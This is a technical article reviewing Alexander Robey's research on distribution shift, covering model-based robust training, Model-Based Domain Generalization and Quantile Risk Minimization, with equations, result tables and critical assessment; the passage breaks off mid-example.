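# Alexander Robey's research on distribution shift and its link to his later work on jailbreaks

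## Natural changes in data and training against a model of them

Alexander Robey is a machine learning researcher who did a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania from 2018 to 2024 under Hamed Hassani and George J. Pappas. Much of the doctoral work is about training image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, to keep working when the lighting, weather, hospital or camera changes. Robey also worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers both subjects.

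Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Classifiers can lose much of their accuracy under a shift that would barely trouble a person. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that fail outside the hospital that supplied their training data. A common cause is a spurious correlation. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but will then miss a cow on a beach.

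Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each bad prediction, and a predictor's expected loss on a given distribution of data is its risk. Developers have only a sample from that distribution, so they choose the predictor f with the lowest average loss over their n training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It gives good reason to expect low risk on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

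In domain generalization, developers train a model on data from several domains, which are sources or conditions such as different hospitals or cameras, and then test it on a domain from which they had no data. (If they have unlabelled data from the test domain, the problem is domain adaptation.) Most domain generalization algorithms look for whatever stays constant across the training domains, in the hope that it will stay constant in the new one too.

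By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty such algorithms, but they had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, DomainBed, and compared nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best competitor averaged 67.2%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings that they tested.

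Some differences between the methods don't show up in the averages. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label, invariant risk minimization reached 70.2% accuracy against ERM's 58.5%. But it did so only with settings tuned on the test domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as a valid benchmark. They suspect that ERM did well because of a larger network, heavy data augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that some rival methods might also improve with these changes.

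Many of these algorithms add a penalty to the training loss. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) hypothesizes that minimizing the two together leaves the training loss too high and so hurts accuracy everywhere. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) warns that even the protocol DomainBed made standard may leak information about the test data.

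Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each image (cropped, flipped, recoloured). The more a developer alters some property of the images, the less the classifier will depend on that property. If the alterations happen to match the differences between domains, accuracy on a new domain should rise. In the DomainBed study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz called this luck and left open how to choose the alterations. That same year, in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) proposed learning them from data. They came to the idea from a different field, the study of adversarial examples.

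### From added noise to a model of the change

An adversarial example is an image with a small, carefully computed disturbance that a person cannot see and that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image by its worst slightly disturbed version:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)\right]$$

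The network's weights are w, and the disturbance δ is the set of numbers added to the image's colour values. The inner maximum finds the disturbance that raises the loss most within a size limit ε, and the outer minimum fits the weights to the disturbed images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner step. It repeatedly changes the colour values a little in the direction that increases the loss, then brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it. Robey and colleagues used twenty repetitions and a limit of 8/255, which means that no colour value could change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

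Snow does not fit this formula. A snowfall changes a great many pixels by large amounts, and a limit ε loose enough to admit it would also admit changes that turn one traffic sign into another. What makes snow manageable is that it changes images in a particular way. The 2020 proposal keeps the two nested problems and swaps the sum x + δ for a function G(x, δ), which the authors call a model of natural variation:

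$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(G(x,\delta),\, y;\, w)\right]$$

G takes an image x and returns the same scene under other conditions. The parameter δ now sets how strong the change is, from a dusting of snow to a blizzard, and Δ is the range of values δ can take. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case of this formula in which G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ contains the disturbances no larger than ε.

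The vector δ is also far smaller than the image. An ImageNet photograph at the size used here has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation has just as many. Robey and colleagues gave δ eight numbers for the learned models on ImageNet, and two were enough for small images of digits.

Sometimes G does not have to be learned. For rotation, it is G(x, δ) = R(δ)x, where R(δ) is a rotation matrix and δ is an angle between 0 and 2π. MNIST digits are white on black, so a few lines of code can change the background colour by giving every pixel with a value of 12 or less the colour δ = (r, g, b).

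Nobody has such a formula for snow, so Robey and colleagues learn G from two collections of images. Collection A might hold street signs in clear weather and collection B street signs in snow. The images need no labels, and they need not come in pairs, so nobody has to photograph the same sign twice. The aim is a statistical match. Draw an image from A, draw δ at random, pass both through G, and the outputs should have the same distribution as the images in B:

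$$\theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; d\big(\mathbb{P}_B,\; G_\theta \,\#\, (\mathbb{P}_A\times\mathbb{P}_\Delta)\big)$$

Here θ denotes the parameters of G, # denotes the distribution of G's outputs, and d measures the distance between distributions.

To solve this, they used an existing image-translation network, MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation). Its encoders split each image into a content code, which should capture what the image shows, and a style code, which should capture the conditions. Its decoders rebuild an image from the two codes. To add snow to a sunny picture, MUNIT keeps the content code, draws a new style code at random, and runs the decoder for snowy images. The style code serves as δ. Training penalizes MUNIT for failing to reconstruct an image, for failing to recover the codes after a translation, and for producing images that a second network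 can distinguish from real ones.

The approach assumes that G preserves the label. With unlabelled images, no term in the training loss checks this directly, so the assumption depends on separating content from style correctly. If G sometimes changed a 30 sign into an 80, the classifier would train on wrong labels.

### Three ways to use G

Neither of the nested problems has an exact solution for a neural network. Robey and colleagues therefore offer three approximations. Each has a setting k and also trains on the unaltered images.

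In its pseudocode, model-based robust training (MRT) draws a separate random δ for each image in a batch and adds up the loss over the batch. It repeats this k times and keeps the set of draws with the highest total loss. This is milder than keeping the worst draw for each image, because high and low losses largely cancel in a batch of 64. If the losses vary roughly normally, the highest of ten totals is only about a fifth of a standard deviation per image above the average, compared with about one and a half when choosing image by image.

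Model-based adversarial training (MAT) is closer to PGD. For each image, it starts from δ = 0 and takes k steps up the gradient of the loss, so G must be differentiable. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random values of δ for each image and trains on all of the results, without searching for hard cases.

### Results on traffic signs and photographs

CURE-TSR is a dataset of traffic signs with graded levels of snow, haze, rain and other conditions, from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). Robey and colleagues trained G on unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2, trained a classifier by MRT on labelled images from level 0, and tested it on levels 3 to 5. The ERM and PGD classifiers also trained on labelled images from level 2, which gave them an advantage. On snow, MRT still reached 70.7% at level 5, against 60.9% for ERM and 61.8% for PGD, though it led ERM by only 1.5 points at level 3. On haze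 at level 5, MRT reached 70.1% and ERM 47.5%.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because the rival classifiers had at least as much information about snow and the test conditions were harsher than any G had learned from. The baseline may be weak, though. The traffic-sign classifiers were small networks with two convolutional layers and a fixed training recipe, and the DomainBed study found that ERM does much better with a large network, strong augmentation and tuning. It is unclear how much of the ten-point advantage would remain against that kind of ERM.

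The experiments on ImageNet did use a large network, ResNet-50. ImageNet-c adds artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs. For each corruption, Robey and his coauthors trained G on ten object classes, then trained classifiers on clean images of fifty other classes and tested them on corrupted images of those fifty. The other baseline was AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes randomly altered copies of each training image.

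| Corruption | ERM | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

MDA beat ERM in every row, by 26 points on brightness. The AugMix scores are hard to trust, because on three of the five corruptions they were below the 2% expected from random guessing among fifty classes. AugMix got under 1% on contrast, which was the easiest corruption for ERM. Robey and colleagues ran the method's public code with its default settings, and the low scores suggest that something went wrong in training or evaluation, so MDA's wins in those three rows are weak evidence of how well AugMix works. On fog, where AugMix evidently worked, it beat MDA by 4.5 points without using any fogged images from ImageNet-c.

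The comparison with ERM has a different weakness. G was trained on images with the same corruption as the test images, though of other objects, while the ERM classifier saw no such images. Some of the gain must therefore come from access to the target conditions. This may not matter to a developer who can collect a few hundred snowy pictures, since the method can use them without labels. But G requires either a collection B or a formula for the change, so a developer who doesn't know what change to expect can't build it.

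The authors also tested their algorithms in the domain adaptation setting, where they gave G unlabelled images from the target domain, and compared the results with ADDA, an established adaptation method. On house numbers that went from dark to bright, ERM scored 30.5%, ADDA 60.1% and MRT 70.9%. This is a good result for MRT, because ADDA had itself improved on ERM. In the other six tests ADDA did worse than plain ERM, in one case scoring 14.7% against 44.5%, so beating it there proves little.

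### Reusing and combining models

Training G is a separate step, so a developer can train it on one dataset and apply it to another. Robey and colleagues trained a G on MNIST digits to turn blue backgrounds red. They then trained classifiers for K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, on blue backgrounds only. On red backgrounds, ERM scored 47.9% and MRT, which used G, scored 89.1%. The gain is large, but the task is easy because a few lines of code can repaint a background. The transfer between two traffic-sign datasets is more persuasive, with a brightness model learned on German signs raising accuracy on darkened CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%.

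Two models can also run in sequence, as G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ). Robey and his coauthors learned separate models for two changes and tested on images that had both, a combination that appeared in none of the training data. MDA beat ERM in all five pairings, by 5 points for brightness with snow and by 36 points for brightness with lowered contrast on ImageNet photographs (49.9% against 13.6%).

### Whether the worst case matters

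The experiments give little sign that finding the worst δ, as the formula requires, matters much. Robey and colleagues varied k on one brightness shift in a dataset of house numbers. MRT scored 81.2% with one draw and reached its best score, 83.2%, with twenty. MDA, which does no search, scored 81.7% with one draw and declined slightly as k grew. MAT did best with one gradient step, scoring 81.9%, and fell to between 75% and 80% with more. Robey and colleagues think the extra steps let MAT find harder conditions. Extra steps might also lead it to values of δ where G produces poor images, since those raise the loss too.

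The tables in Robey's dissertation show this more clearly because they list MRT with one draw and with ten side by side. With one draw, the program does no search and simply trains on a random δ. In twelve tests on single datasets, the ten-draw version did better in four, by at most 0.6 points, and worse in six. The 89.1% on K-MNIST came from the one-draw version, and ten draws gave 89.3%. This is about what one would expect, given how weakly MRT searches.

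MAT does search properly, image by image, with mixed results. In one of the dissertation's tests, on house numbers that went from low to high contrast, it reached 40.7%, while MRT with one draw reached 60.2%. Robey explains that gradient steps explore only the area near the starting point, while random draws cover the whole of Δ. This is plausible for a dial with two settings, since a handful of random draws can cover it fairly well. But in the 2020 paper's adaptation tests, MAT did better on German signs that went from dark to bright, with 64.8% against 50.4% for MRT, so hard cases sometimes help. Most of the improvement over ERM, though, seems to come from having G at all, and the method could be described more plainly as data augmentation with a learned alteration.

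The method therefore depends heavily on the quality of G. To test this, Robey and his coauthors saved copies of one contrast model at eight points in its training, from 10 iterations to 4,000, and trained classifiers with each. The 10-iteration copy produced noise, and classifiers trained with it did about as well as the baseline. Accuracy rose as G improved.

It is harder to judge how well G would reproduce real weather. The brightness and contrast tests on house numbers and German signs used real variation, which came from sorting photographs by pixel values. The snow, haze, fog and rain in CURE-TSR and ImageNet-c are artificial, so G had to imitate computer-generated effects, which is probably easier than imitating real weather. Robey and colleagues note that a learned G is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions, and they leave open when a developer can rely on one.

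## Model-Based Domain Generalization: the same prediction in every domain

The 2020 method needs images of the conditions in which a classifier will be used. Developers of a tumour classifier often have no images from the hospitals that will later use it, though they may have some from several other hospitals. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (MBDG), Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) learn G from the variation among the training domains. They then train the classifier to give the same prediction whichever domain's style G applies to an image.

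Its goal is a low risk in the worst domain:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e),\,Y^e)\right]$$

Here $e$ is a domain, and $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are an image and a label drawn from it. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every domain where the classifier could be used, so nobody can compute the maximum from training data alone. The 2022 method asks for low risk on most domains instead of all. No algorithm can do well on arbitrary domains, so Robey and his coauthors have to restrict how domains may differ.

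### Covariate shift and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the images change but the relation between image and label stays the same. For example, laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and the colours vary from hospital to hospital, but a slide's colour doesn't affect whether the tissue contains a tumour.

Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. The standard example is ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits sorted into two classes and coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the class 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the last. A red digit therefore probably belongs to one class in the first domain and to the other in the last.

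The theory covers covariate shift only. It assumes that one function G, which the 2021 paper calls a domain transformation model, generates every domain from a common source: $X^e$ has the same distribution as G(X, e). X is the underlying image before any hospital has left its mark on it, and nobody observes it. The other assumption is that the label does not depend on the domain:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=y \mid X=x) = \mathbb{P}(Y^e=y \mid X^e=G(x,e)) \quad \text{for all } e$$

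### How invariance removes the maximum

Under these assumptions, the risk in domain e equals the risk on the underlying images after G has moved them into that domain:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(G(X,e)),\,Y)\right]$$

Now consider only predictors that are G-invariant, meaning that f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every domain and almost every image. For such a predictor the right-hand side is just $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which no longer contains e. The risk is the same in every domain and there is no worst one to look for. This leaves ordinary risk minimization under a constraint:

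$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)=f(G(x,e)) \;\text{ for all } e$$

The two problems are equivalent only among G-invariant predictors. The proof leaves open whether a predictor whose predictions vary somewhat between domains could have a lower worst-domain risk. Invariance can also reduce accuracy, because if G alters something the diagnosis depends on, an invariant classifier cannot use it.

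### The margin, the dual problem and the bound

Exact equality is too strict for a neural network, so the method allows a small margin γ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f(X),\,f(G(X,e))\big)\right] \le \gamma \quad \text{for all } e$$

The distance d is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. To train under this constraint, Robey and colleagues turn to the dual problem, in which each of the m training domains has a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$ that acts as a price on violations:

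$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_\theta\;\; \hat R(\theta) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e\left[\hat d_e(\theta)-\gamma\right]$$

The network's weights are now θ, $\hat R$ is the average loss on the data, and $\hat d_e$ is the measured distance between predictions for domain e. If the distance exceeds γ, the bracket is positive and the maximization raises its multiplier.

The main theorem compares P⋆, the lowest risk under exact invariance, with D̂, the value of this dual problem. With high probability,

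$$|P^\star-\hat D| \;\le\; L\gamma \;+\; \epsilon k\,(1+\|\lambda^\star\|) \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The term Lγ accounts for the effect of the margin γ, where L limits how fast the best achievable risk can change as γ grows. The middle term arises because a network of fixed size cannot represent every function. It depends on the approximation error ε, a constant k and the size of the best multipliers λ⋆ for a slightly stricter version of the problem. These multipliers are large when the constraints are hard to satisfy. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples N grows.

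The bound has no term for the error in a learned G, because the theorem takes the true G as given. None of its terms depends on the number or variety of training domains either. This is a serious gap, since P⋆ involves every possible domain and D̂ only the training ones. One step of the proof holds only if a network that satisfies the constraints in the training domains also satisfies them in all the others, which a developer cannot check. The bound gives no assurance about a new hospital that uses a stain the learned G never produces.

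### The algorithm

The program starts from a batch of labelled images drawn from all the training domains together. For each image, MUNIT keeps the content, draws a random style and generates a second version. The program computes the usual loss on the originals and the average distance between the predictions for the two versions. It takes one gradient step on the loss plus λ times the distance, and then updates λ:

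$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda+\eta\,(\text{distance}-\gamma)\}$$

Suppose λ is 1, the step size η is 0.5, the measured distance is 0.105 and γ is 0.025. The distance exceeds the margin by 0.08, so λ rises by 0.04 to 1.04, and the next gradient step puts slightly more weight on invariance. If the distance then fell to 0.005, λ would drop to 1.03.

The classification loss doesn't include the generated images. The network only has to make the same prediction for each generated image as for its original, whether or not that prediction is correct. Leaving the generated images out of the loss gives little protection if G fails to preserve the label, because the penalty would still push the classifier to treat the two versions alike.

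A second theorem shows that alternating updates of θ and λ end up close to P⋆, but the theorem requires nearly exact minimization over θ in every round. The program instead takes a single gradient step and keeps one λ for all domains, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

### Results

| Dataset | ERM | Best rival | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue, by hospital) | 73.3% | 73.3% (ERM) | 94.8% |
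| FMoW (land use in aerial images) | 51.3% | 51.3% (ERM) | 52.3% |
| PACS (art, cartoons, photos, sketches) | 83.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.2% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| ColoredMNIST | 36.7% | 40.7% | 68.5% |

The gain on Camelyon17 is the most impressive, because the images and the differences between hospitals are real. The scores for the other methods come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and Robey and colleagues used the same network and hyperparameter search as that paper. MBDG's results also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over ten runs, compared with 9.9 for ERM.

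They attribute the gain to G, which had learned to vary colour and brightness. When they replaced G with standard alterations, such as random changes in brightness and contrast, accuracy remained high, though the learned G did best. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the classifier insensitive to colour, which doesn't always require a learned model. They did not test ERM trained on recoloured images on this dataset, so it is hard to say how much the constraint adds to plain augmentation.

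MBDG's advantage on PACS comes from the sketch domain, where it scored 85.2%, 6.6 points above any other method. Over the other three domains it averaged 85.6%, and ERM averaged 85.7%. MBDG's gain on FMoW was only one point, and on VLCS it did worse than CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains.

### ColoredMNIST and the ablations

ColoredMNIST violates the assumption that labels do not depend on the domain, but MBDG still outscored every other method on it by nearly 28 points. Accuracy is capped at 75% because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. In the domain with reversed colours, ERM relied on colour and scored 10.0%, while MBDG scored 63.5%.

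This works because G recolours digits. A classifier that must give a red 5 and a green 5 the same answer cannot rely on colour, but it can still use shape, which relates to the label in the same way in every domain. The success depends on G changing exactly the misleading feature, which here is colour.

It would matter if G had learned from the test domain. According to the paper's appendix, Robey and colleagues trained MUNIT on the pooled training domains, with the pool as both source and target, but they give no separate details for ColoredMNIST. The training domains would be enough to learn G for that dataset, because each contains both colours.

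They also tested simpler variants. Each column shows accuracy on the named test domain.

| Training method | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| ERM on original and generated images | 72.0 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| Fixed penalty, loss includes generated images | 73.3 | 73.7 | 27.2 | 58.1 |
| Updated λ, loss includes generated images | 72.7 | 71.4 | 33.2 | 59.0 |
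| MBDG: updated λ, loss on originals only | 73.7 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

Robey and colleagues attribute MBDG's ten-point lead over the fixed penalty to the updates of λ. But their pseudocode shows a second difference, which is that the fixed-penalty version includes generated images in its classification loss. When both versions include those images, updating λ adds only 0.9 points. The rest of the lead appears when the generated images are removed from the loss, and Robey and colleagues do not explain why that should help so much. The updates do enforce the constraint, since they brought the distance down to the margin of 0.025 while the fixed penalty left it well above, but it is less clear that they account for the accuracy.

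### How the choice of settings moves the scores

For PACS, VLCS and ColoredMNIST, Robey and colleagues left out one training domain at a time and chose the settings, such as the learning rate, that did best on the left-out domains. A common alternative is to choose the settings that do best on held-out images from the training domains. The DomainBed averages quoted earlier come from this alternative, which Robey also used for the 2022 method's results on the DomainBed datasets.

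The choice of rule affects PACS scores a lot. ERM scores 83.0% under the leave-one-domain-out rule and 85.5% under the alternative. SagNet, a method that discourages reliance on image style, goes from 82.3% to 86.3%, according to figures reprinted in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). MBDG's lead of 1.9 points over the best rival is smaller than the 2.5 points ERM gains under the alternative rule. MBDG might also improve under that rule. But the 2021 paper describes 85.6% as the best known result on PACS, and this is true only among scores chosen the same way.

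Repeating an experiment can reverse the ranking of two methods. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different sites, the published averages are 46.1% for ERM and 47.6% for CORAL. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of both, with 49.0% for ERM and 41.6% for CORAL. Gaps of one or two points on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence, but the gaps on Camelyon17 and ColoredMNIST are far too large to dismiss for this reason.

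### Domain generalization after large-scale pretraining

Wiles and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, training more than 85,000 networks to test 19 methods. Augmentation, whether learned or designed by hand, and pretraining both brought large gains over ERM in many cases, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

Pretraining has since made high scores on these benchmarks much easier to reach. CLIP is a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by plain ERM on the features of a large CLIP model averages 98.6% on PACS. That is 13 points above MBDG's result, which used a much smaller network, and it leaves almost no room for a special method to improve accuracy.

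Part of the explanation is that the test domains are no longer new to the model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites an experiment in which CLIP, retrained on natural photographs alone, did about as well on unfamiliar data as models trained only on ImageNet. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also identifies the variety of domains in the training data as critical.

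Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested what domain generalization methods add. On PACS, their CLIP model scored 97.0% zero-shot. Further training by ERM on the other PACS domains lowered that to 85.2%. The best method reached 97.2%, so its main benefit was avoiding that drop. The researchers then used CLIP to separate images that matched the text of their correct label well from those that matched it poorly. On the poorly matched images, ERM averaged 47.0% across five datasets, the best combination of methods 57.2%, and a model that had also trained on the test domain 75.8%.

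So domain generalization methods can still help where pretraining is weak, but the gains come mostly from methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state or average its weights during training. CORAL, which encourages similar features in every domain, scored 45.8%, slightly below ERM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* also reports that training CLIP to stop a second network from identifying an image's domain does worse than ordinary fine-tuning. MBDG constrains predictions rather than internal features, so it may not fail in the same way, but Teterwak and colleagues did not test it.

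Some researchers are more optimistic. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) calls such techniques essential, citing an average of 70.9% for its method against 62.5% for zero-shot CLIP. But two earlier methods had already reached 70.6% and 70.7%, and zero-shot CLIP had not been trained on the task. Linear probing, which trains only a final layer on frozen features, is a harder baseline to beat. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), only the paper's own method clearly outperformed it across many networks.

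Results are similar outside still images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that specialized methods improve only marginally on ERM. The best method beat ERM by one point on sentiment analysis but by eight on motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%), so this conclusion fits the first task better than the second. The stronger finding is that no method is consistently best. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults.

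Pretraining has not removed the problem that MBDG addressed, and shifts between hospitals remain hard to handle. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models pretrained on tissue images and found that most group images by medical centre more clearly than by biological class. *PRISM* (2026) transferred eight such models between the Camelyon17 hospitals and found that how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends mostly on the target hospital. Testing MBDG's constraint on one of these models would be more informative than gaining another point of accuracy on PACS.

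### Certifying a classifier against G

Accuracy on generated images is an average, so a classifier with high accuracy may still fail on some versions of an image. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (chapter 7 of Robey's dissertation), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) try to prove that no such failure exists within a given range. They join G and the classifier into one network and check whether any setting z of G, up to size δ, changes a correct prediction.

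Existing verification programs work best on networks made of straight-line pieces, but image generators usually end in S-shaped functions. Wu and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, which also admits some outputs that the real network can't produce. If the program finds no failure among this larger set of outputs, the real network has none. Otherwise, they check the failure against the true curve. If it is spurious, they add tighter lines around that point and run the program again.

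They tested handwritten digits under shear, a slanting distortion, with G learned from artificially altered images. At δ = 0.1 they certified 62.4% of the digits that the ERM classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 86.6% for a classifier trained by model-based data augmentation, a method from the 2020 paper. Accuracy was a poor predictor of the certified rate. Classifiers trained by invariant risk minimization and by PGD had similar accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified rates of 37.0% and 73.8%.

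The networks were far smaller than a ResNet, and the guarantee weakened quickly as the range grew. In a separate test of an ERM classifier, Wu and colleagues certified 76 of 100 digits at δ = 0.1 and 4 at δ = 0.2. The proof applies only to images that G can produce. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its value depends on how well G captures the real shift, and propose that people inspect both G's images and the failures the verifier finds.

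## Quantile Risk Minimization: doing well on most domains

MBDG trains a model for low risk in the worst domain and needs a function G that describes how domains differ. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Cian Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) instead seek low risk on most domains, and in place of G they assume that the training and test domains are random draws from one distribution over domains. Robey, joint first author with Eastwood, worked on the problem formulation, some of the theory, the writing and the experiments on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts.

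A predictor with low average risk can still fail on a large group of domains. Eastwood and colleagues wrote that such predictors "provably" lack robustness, which Robey softened to "can lack" in the dissertation. Worst-case training may reduce accuracy everywhere to protect against one domain that will probably never occur. It also requires some limit on how domains may differ, such as MBDG's G. Eastwood and colleagues object that such limits are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes the shift. Their alternative comes from control theory and the analysis of algorithms, where researchers often replace a guarantee for every case with one that holds with high probability.

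### The quantile objective

Let $\mathbb{Q}$ be the distribution over domains and $\mathcal{R}^e(f)$ the risk of predictor f in domain e. For a chosen level α, quantile risk minimization (QRM) solves

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\{\mathcal{R}^e(f)\le t\}\ge\alpha$$

For a given f, the smallest t that meets the constraint is the α-quantile of f's risks across domains. If α is 0.9 and this t is 0.4, a randomly drawn domain has at least a 90% chance of giving a risk of 0.4 or less. With α = 1, t is the worst-case risk, ignoring domains with zero probability. With α = 0.5, t is the median risk, and minimizing it matches average-case training only if the mean and median risk are equal for every predictor.

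Hospitals can differ in many ways, but the objective depends on those differences only through each hospital's risk, which is a single number. The method therefore does not require G.

Suppose there are ten equally likely domains. Predictor A has a risk of 0.2 on nine of them and 2.0 on the tenth, while predictor B has a risk of 0.5 on all ten.

| Criterion | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.5 | A |
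| 0.9-quantile | 0.2 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.95-quantile | 2.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 0.5 | B |

The quantile doesn't reflect how bad the remaining domains are. If A's risk on the tenth domain rose to 200, its 0.9-quantile would still be 0.2. A related measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average risk over the worst 1 − α of domains. At α = 0.9, A's CVaR is 2.0, so B is better by this measure. Eastwood and colleagues discuss CVaR in an appendix but minimize the quantile, although minimizing CVaR would be safer for patients at the tenth hospital.

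### The EQRM algorithm

Developers don't know $\mathbb{Q}$ and have only m training domains, so the practical version, empirical QRM (EQRM), starts by computing the average loss, or risk, on each training domain. It then puts a small bell curve around each of the m risks and averages the curves, which is called kernel density estimation. It finds the α-quantile of the resulting smooth distribution and takes a gradient step to lower that quantile.

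Without the smoothing, the estimate would give no probability to any risk above the largest one seen in training, so even α = 1 would only mean the worst training domain. The smoothed distribution has a tail that extends further, and by default the bell curves widen in proportion to the standard deviation of the risks. A simpler version of EQRM, which fits one normal curve to all the risks, shows the effect:

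$$\min_f\; \hat\mu_f + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_f$$

Here $\hat\mu_f$ and $\hat\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the risks across training domains, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. When α is very close to 1, EQRM strongly prefers predictors with equal risks in all training domains. It is therefore closely related to V-REx, an earlier method that penalizes the variance of the risks.

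Smoothing can also change which predictor EQRM selects. If the ten domains above were the training set, A's smoothed 0.9-quantile would be about 1.25 under the default width, so EQRM would select B. It would select A only if α fell below about 0.7. Eastwood and colleagues also used Silverman's rule, another standard way to set the width, which depends on the interquartile range when that is the smaller measure of spread. A's interquartile range is zero, so this rule would do no smoothing and EQRM would select A at α = 0.9. With few domains, the choice of width can therefore matter as much as α.

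### How many domains the guarantee needs

The main theorem compares the true quantile function $F_f^{-1}$ of a predictor's risks with the estimate $\hat F_f^{-1}$. With high probability,

$$\sup_f\,\left|F_f^{-1}(\alpha-\epsilon_2)-\hat F_f^{-1}(\alpha)\right| \le \epsilon_1$$

The error ε₁ shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, and ε₂ shrinks as the number of domains grows. If ε₂ were 0.05, a predictor trained for the 0.9-quantile would have a guarantee only for the 0.85-quantile. The theorem improves on MBDG's bound, which has no term for the number of training domains, and it doesn't assume any particular type of shift.

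But with the constants in the full theorem, keeping ε₂ to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes more than 32,000 domains, even before allowing for the bias from smoothing and the variety of possible predictors. Bounds of this kind are usually loose, and in a simulated regression task with only 1,000 domains, each α tested gave the lowest risk at its own quantile. The estimates became less accurate with fewer domains. Eastwood and colleagues accept that α then still controls how cautious the predictor is, but no longer has a precise meaning as a probability.

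### When EQRM recovers the causal predictor

The same simulation shows what happens as α approaches 1. A variable $X_1$ helps to cause the label Y, and Y in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

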